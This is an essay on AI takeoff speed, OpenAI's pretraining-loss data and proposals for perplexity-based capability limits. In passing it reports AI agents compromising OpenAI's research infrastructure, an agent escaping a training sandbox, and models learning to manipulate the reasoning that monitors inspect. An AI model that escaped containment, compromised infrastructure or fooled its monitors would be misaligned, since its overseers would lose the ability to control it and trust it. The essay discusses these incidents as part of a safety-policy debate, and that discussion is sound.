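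Pachocki's account of AI history gives this worry some support. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), published the same day as OpenAI's measurements, he described new algorithms largely as discoveries made while scaling up, and wrote that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to accompany access to computing power. If that remains true, a million automated researchers with no additional chips would achieve much less than one would expect from their number. He also expects AI to improve the hardware, which could eventually ease that limit.

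Safety concerns could also slow the loop. Pachocki expected a lack of confidence in monitoring to increasingly hold back AI progress, because models are getting better at manipulating the written reasoning that OpenAI inspects for signs of misbehaviour. In August, OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure research environments after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, but researchers shifted work to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline.

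### Pachocki's forecast and the falling loss

In the same essay, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's internal results led him to strongly expect that AI could keep advancing at its recent speed all the way to RSI. He expected capabilities to improve at least as much over the next few years as they had over the past three, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development. The forecast does not cover how much faster progress will become after RSI, which determines the gap between AGI and superintelligence. He also wrote that he did not mean that greatly accelerating the research was the right thing to do.

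Pachocki did not identify those results, but in November he published some of OpenAI's internal data in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". It does this for every token (a word or piece of a word), and evaluators average the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities.

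OpenAI tests its models on part of its own code. KIberblick lists the main values and what Pachocki associated with them. Each percentage below is calculated from one of these values and is the typical probability (a geometric average) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
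| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | 45% or more | current models | large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | a newer model | groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | expected next range | further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki wrote that "we could conceivably see a similar avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. OpenAI's leaders had also used the word "conceivably" about superintelligence in May 2023. News reports sometimes omitted this hedge. For example, the headline of Kanchwala's *OpenAI Calls For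 Common AI Safety Limits* referred to a warning of major breakthroughs "by 2027", which presents Pachocki's earliest date as a deadline.

The comparison with mathematics has a weakness. People or software can check a proof without training a model, but researchers have to train models to test a new pretraining method, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones. The shortage of computing power would therefore limit work on a large number of pretraining ideas much sooner than it would limit work on a large number of proofs.

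### What happened in February 2026?

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for METR, which cover 13 models. It fits two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and finds that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The ratio depends on the method, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten.

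OpenAI's own measurements suggest that the break came too early to mark the moment when AI began to speed up AI research. Its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers until June. Work that produced a better model in February or March must also have begun earlier, when the agents were weaker and researchers used them less.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, proposed a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used computing power it already had for several larger training runs. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough, because outsiders estimate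 that the largest runs take three or four. gw did not claim to know that this is what happened, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

I find this more convincing than a sudden takeoff of automated research, partly because the earlier data are so flat. A fall of 0.022 a year totals about 0.08 between 2022 and early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for roughly that much. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. The sevenfold acceleration therefore compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had hardly improved. If gw is right, the acceleration is also a small example of the compute overhang that Altman hoped in 2023 to avoid.

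The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, and a better model can get the same score as an older one. That could make progress before 2026 look slower than it was and exaggerate the break, but it would not by itself produce the steep fall afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase considers an artefact possible but unlikely.

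Anthropic's data make it even less likely that the faster fall in OpenAI's loss is purely an artefact. Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December, and Techkoll reported that METR found it also seems to fall faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR attributed part of this difference to the flatness of OpenAI's earlier curve. The companies use different test data, so their loss values aren't directly comparable, but a fault in OpenAI's test set would not affect Anthropic's results.

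Raschka wanted to see the same chart with training computation instead of the date on the horizontal axis, which would help separate the explanations. If the 2026 models lie on the old line, OpenAI mainly used more computing power, and if they fall below it, the methods improved. The chart still would not show whether people or agents had found the better methods.

### From a lower loss to a shorter gap

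If loss kept falling at METR's recent rate, a model at 0.76 would have a successor in Pachocki's next range, 0.68 to 0.70, within about five or six months. At the earlier rate, it would take about three years. Neither figure is a forecast of superintelligence, because nobody has established what log-perplexity corresponds to AGI or to superintelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and Pachocki did not know what his next range would bring. He also said that nobody knows how low the loss can go, and that near the floor a small improvement might mean a large leap in ability.

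Pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, yet models became far better at mathematics and programming. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards models for solving problems. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explained in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Kaplan still considers loss an excellent tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining.

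The mismatch also appears in 2026, but in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, while two indices that combine results from many tests, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no change in trend at that point. Three METR researchers suggested a reason on 5 December, according to Techkoll. Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning, and improvements in that skill can raise test scores while the loss stays nearly flat. Ability could therefore have grown steadily, first through better reasoning and later through better pretraining. METR presented this as a hypothesis. If it is correct, the steep part of the loss curve reflects a change in the source of progress, and the overall pace may have changed much less.

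OpenAI's September data are more useful for judging the gap, despite their weaknesses. They show that AI was already doing a good deal of the work before OpenAI had an automated researcher. Research will probably be moving faster when AGI arrives than it did in 2023, so estimates based on the 2023 pace are likely to make the gap too long. The size of that error depends on how much agents speed up model improvement when the supply of computing power stays the same, a figure OpenAI has not published.

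## Do OpenAI's leaders think the pace should be limited?

Since 2023, OpenAI's leaders have treated the speed of takeoff as partly a choice. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that coordination among AGI developers "to slow down at critical junctures will likely be important", because a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. He thought society might need the time to adapt even if developers could solve the technical problems without slowing down. He also wrote that at some point it "may be important" for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increase the computing power used to create new models. He did not suggest a rate or say which junctures he considered critical.

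Three months later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed limiting capability rather than computing power. They suggested that companies could agree to let frontier capability grow only at "a certain rate per year", with a new international organization to back the agreement. They said there were many other options, such as a project set up by major governments that existing companies would join. They opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether, because the cost of building it was falling and the number of builders was rising. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

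A yearly cap on capability would set a minimum length for takeoff. If superintelligence is ten units above AGI and the cap is two units a year, takeoff would last at least five years, however good AI becomes at research. A cap on computing power would not guarantee a minimum, since better algorithms get more out of the same chips. But inspectors can count chips and track electricity use, while in 2023 there was no agreed unit of capability.

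### Steering towards RSI while asking for a slowdown

In September 2026, in *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also said OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to Pachocki, it could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on that more, but it considers RSI and automated alignment research more urgent.

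He gave a competitive reason for this. OpenAI believes that RSI is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research", just as it decided around 2017 that scaling was the only way to reach the frontier and influence the effects of AGI. OpenAI can believe this and still want everyone to slow down, as a country can build weapons while negotiating to limit them if it thinks nobody would listen to it unarmed. But every leading lab can reason the same way, and then each one's effort to keep up makes the others go faster. The influence OpenAI gains by racing justifies speeding up the other labs only if OpenAI eventually uses it to slow the race.

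Pachocki also argued that progress on alignment has usually accompanied general progress in AI, so researchers should use automated research on alignment too. That works only if alignment gains enough from automation to keep up. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts doubt that it will, and Pachocki warned that alignment may not advance sufficiently faster than intelligence. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it did not yet know how to get to "aligned, full RSI" safely.

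The other argument was that people need protection from dangerous AI. Pachocki called this the strongest reason he saw to keep training much smarter models quickly, though he said it must not become an excuse for recklessness. It is a good reason to stay ahead of developers who would ignore an agreement, but a weaker reason to race those who would sign it.

His case therefore explains why OpenAI would not want to fall far behind, but it doesn't show that moving towards RSI at the current speed is safe. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined OpenAI's nonprofit board that week to help oversee safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level.

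Two days after that statement, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). On those terms, OpenAI's slowdown would depend on its rivals.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI had already slowed some of its work by then. On 20 July, after discovering that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs the isolated environments used for training. It later restored the service with additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not stop all research. Some work resumed under stronger controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class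 models went to testing safety and security improvements.

The later restrictions on Astra are better evidence about partial limits, because researchers moved most of the freed computing power to other models. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads it analysed, and that the total fell by only about 2%. The restrictions did not fail, since they were meant to contain a dangerous model rather than slow research, but they suggest that limiting one class of model would do little to lengthen takeoff if researchers used the chips to develop its successor. OpenAI concluded that discussions of the pace of AI should also cover what happens to computing power when new controls restrict its use.

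OpenAI paused again in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Both pauses were responses to something that had already gone wrong, but in November OpenAI's leaders proposed limits that would apply beforehand.

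### A ceiling instead of a speed limit

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until people could understand and monitor AI well enough (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The limits would rest on "perplexity and other measurements", and each would come with a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. Perplexity rises and falls with the log-perplexity in OpenAI's data, so a limit would be a value that developers agree not to go below.

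Pachocki wanted a measure that works regardless of how much of the research AI does. Don't Worry About the Vase quoted a METR employee known as Tenobrus, speaking personally, who thought perplexity was a better measure than computing power because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on the growth of computing power, which Altman suggested in 2023, would not cover those gains.

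Altman and Brockman turned the idea into two principles on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is to require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

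OpenAI's leaders were worried about aligned AI as well as misaligned AI. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023, Altman and Brockman had stressed how hard it would be to stop anyone from building it. The two positions are compatible, but one company's refusal to build superintelligence would not stop the others.

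The yearly cap proposed in 2023 would let capability keep rising on schedule even if safety research failed, whereas the 2026 principles would stop progress at each limit until the safeguards were good enough, however long that took. If developers kept to the 2026 limits, the gap between AGI and superintelligence would depend largely on how fast safety research advances, and a forecast based only on chips and algorithms would underestimate it.

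Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a "speed limit" on the same day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei had previously called for 60. Such a wait matters most when self-improvement is fast. If superintelligence took five generations of AI, with one wait in each, 14-day waits would add ten weeks and 60-day waits would add about ten months. Either delay would be a small part of a ten-year takeoff but would make a one-month takeoff impossible.

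### No number, no enforcer, no date

Constantin pointed out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In a short comment with the same title as their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) added that each lab would be scoring itself on its own private code.

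OpenAI has partly answered early criticism that it was not making a specific proposal. Davidmanheim reports that three of its employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, replied to it. Pachocki had asked the industry to write a standard that would set the first limit, and his September essay had suggested who might enforce one. Altman noted that labs had already agreed under the White House Accord to develop safety standards.

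On 7 December Pachocki told *MIT Technology Review* that "we must establish a stopping point", but he has not publicly proposed one. Leaving the number open is reasonable at the start of a negotiation, but at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain calculated, OpenAI's models could reach Pachocki's next range in about half a year.

Landymore mocked Altman for worrying about the speed of a technology he is building himself. OpenAI replies that without shared rules, cautious labs fall behind. The September pause somewhat supports this, since OpenAI acted alone and says it was worse off for doing so. Still, a company can support a limit that binds only when everyone agrees without giving anything up in the meantime. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that the AI companies have no real plan for keeping control of superintelligence. His example from OpenAI was Barak, whose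 approach would need a cap on the rate of progress that Barak does not know how to set or implement.

### Would a limit on perplexity slow takeoff?

Kaplan welcomed the release of OpenAI's data and agreed that AI should not improve itself without human oversight, but saw three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds, companies can alter it by changing how they train or test a model, and a cap would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures behind the first point, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of capability.

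| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. He fitted a line to 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict a model's capability score from its release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. That is 52% as fast, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so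 a cap would roughly halve the pace at most. A one-year takeoff would then last almost two years. Ivanov was unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. Companies facing a real cap would probably also put more effort into reinforcement learning than these developers did, which would make the slowdown smaller.

Kaplan also thought a shift towards reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's September essay supports this concern. He wrote that a model whose thinking seems aligned can learn to bend that thinking to reach difficult goals if training pushes it hard enough towards them. But the same essay contains a reason to limit pretraining. Better pretraining makes models smarter without written reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. A cap on perplexity might therefore preserve OpenAI's main monitoring method, even if it slows overall progress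 only modestly. That fits Pachocki's wish to tie the limit to monitoring, and his phrase "and other measurements" leaves room for a second limit on reinforcement learning.

Some technical objections are easier to answer. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which would make them appear closer to any limit. OpenAI's employees said this was easy to adjust for, and Ivanov did so. The labs would also need a common test text in place of their private code.

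Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never output the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be as capable as its developer likes. Davidmanheim thought most plausible alternatives would be even easier to game.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting under Davidmanheim's post, argued that a limit on finished models could make the next stretch of takeoff faster, even if everyone were honest. Labs could keep discovering better algorithms while they wait, and capability could jump when the limit rises or when someone steals the algorithms and ignores the limit. A compute overhang would have a similar effect. Stein-Perlman preferred caps on computing power or delays in deployment. oaoage reports that Kaplan's answer was to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also raised the idea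 of placing outside evaluators inside the labs, where they could see whether research was accelerating even while every released model obeyed the limit.
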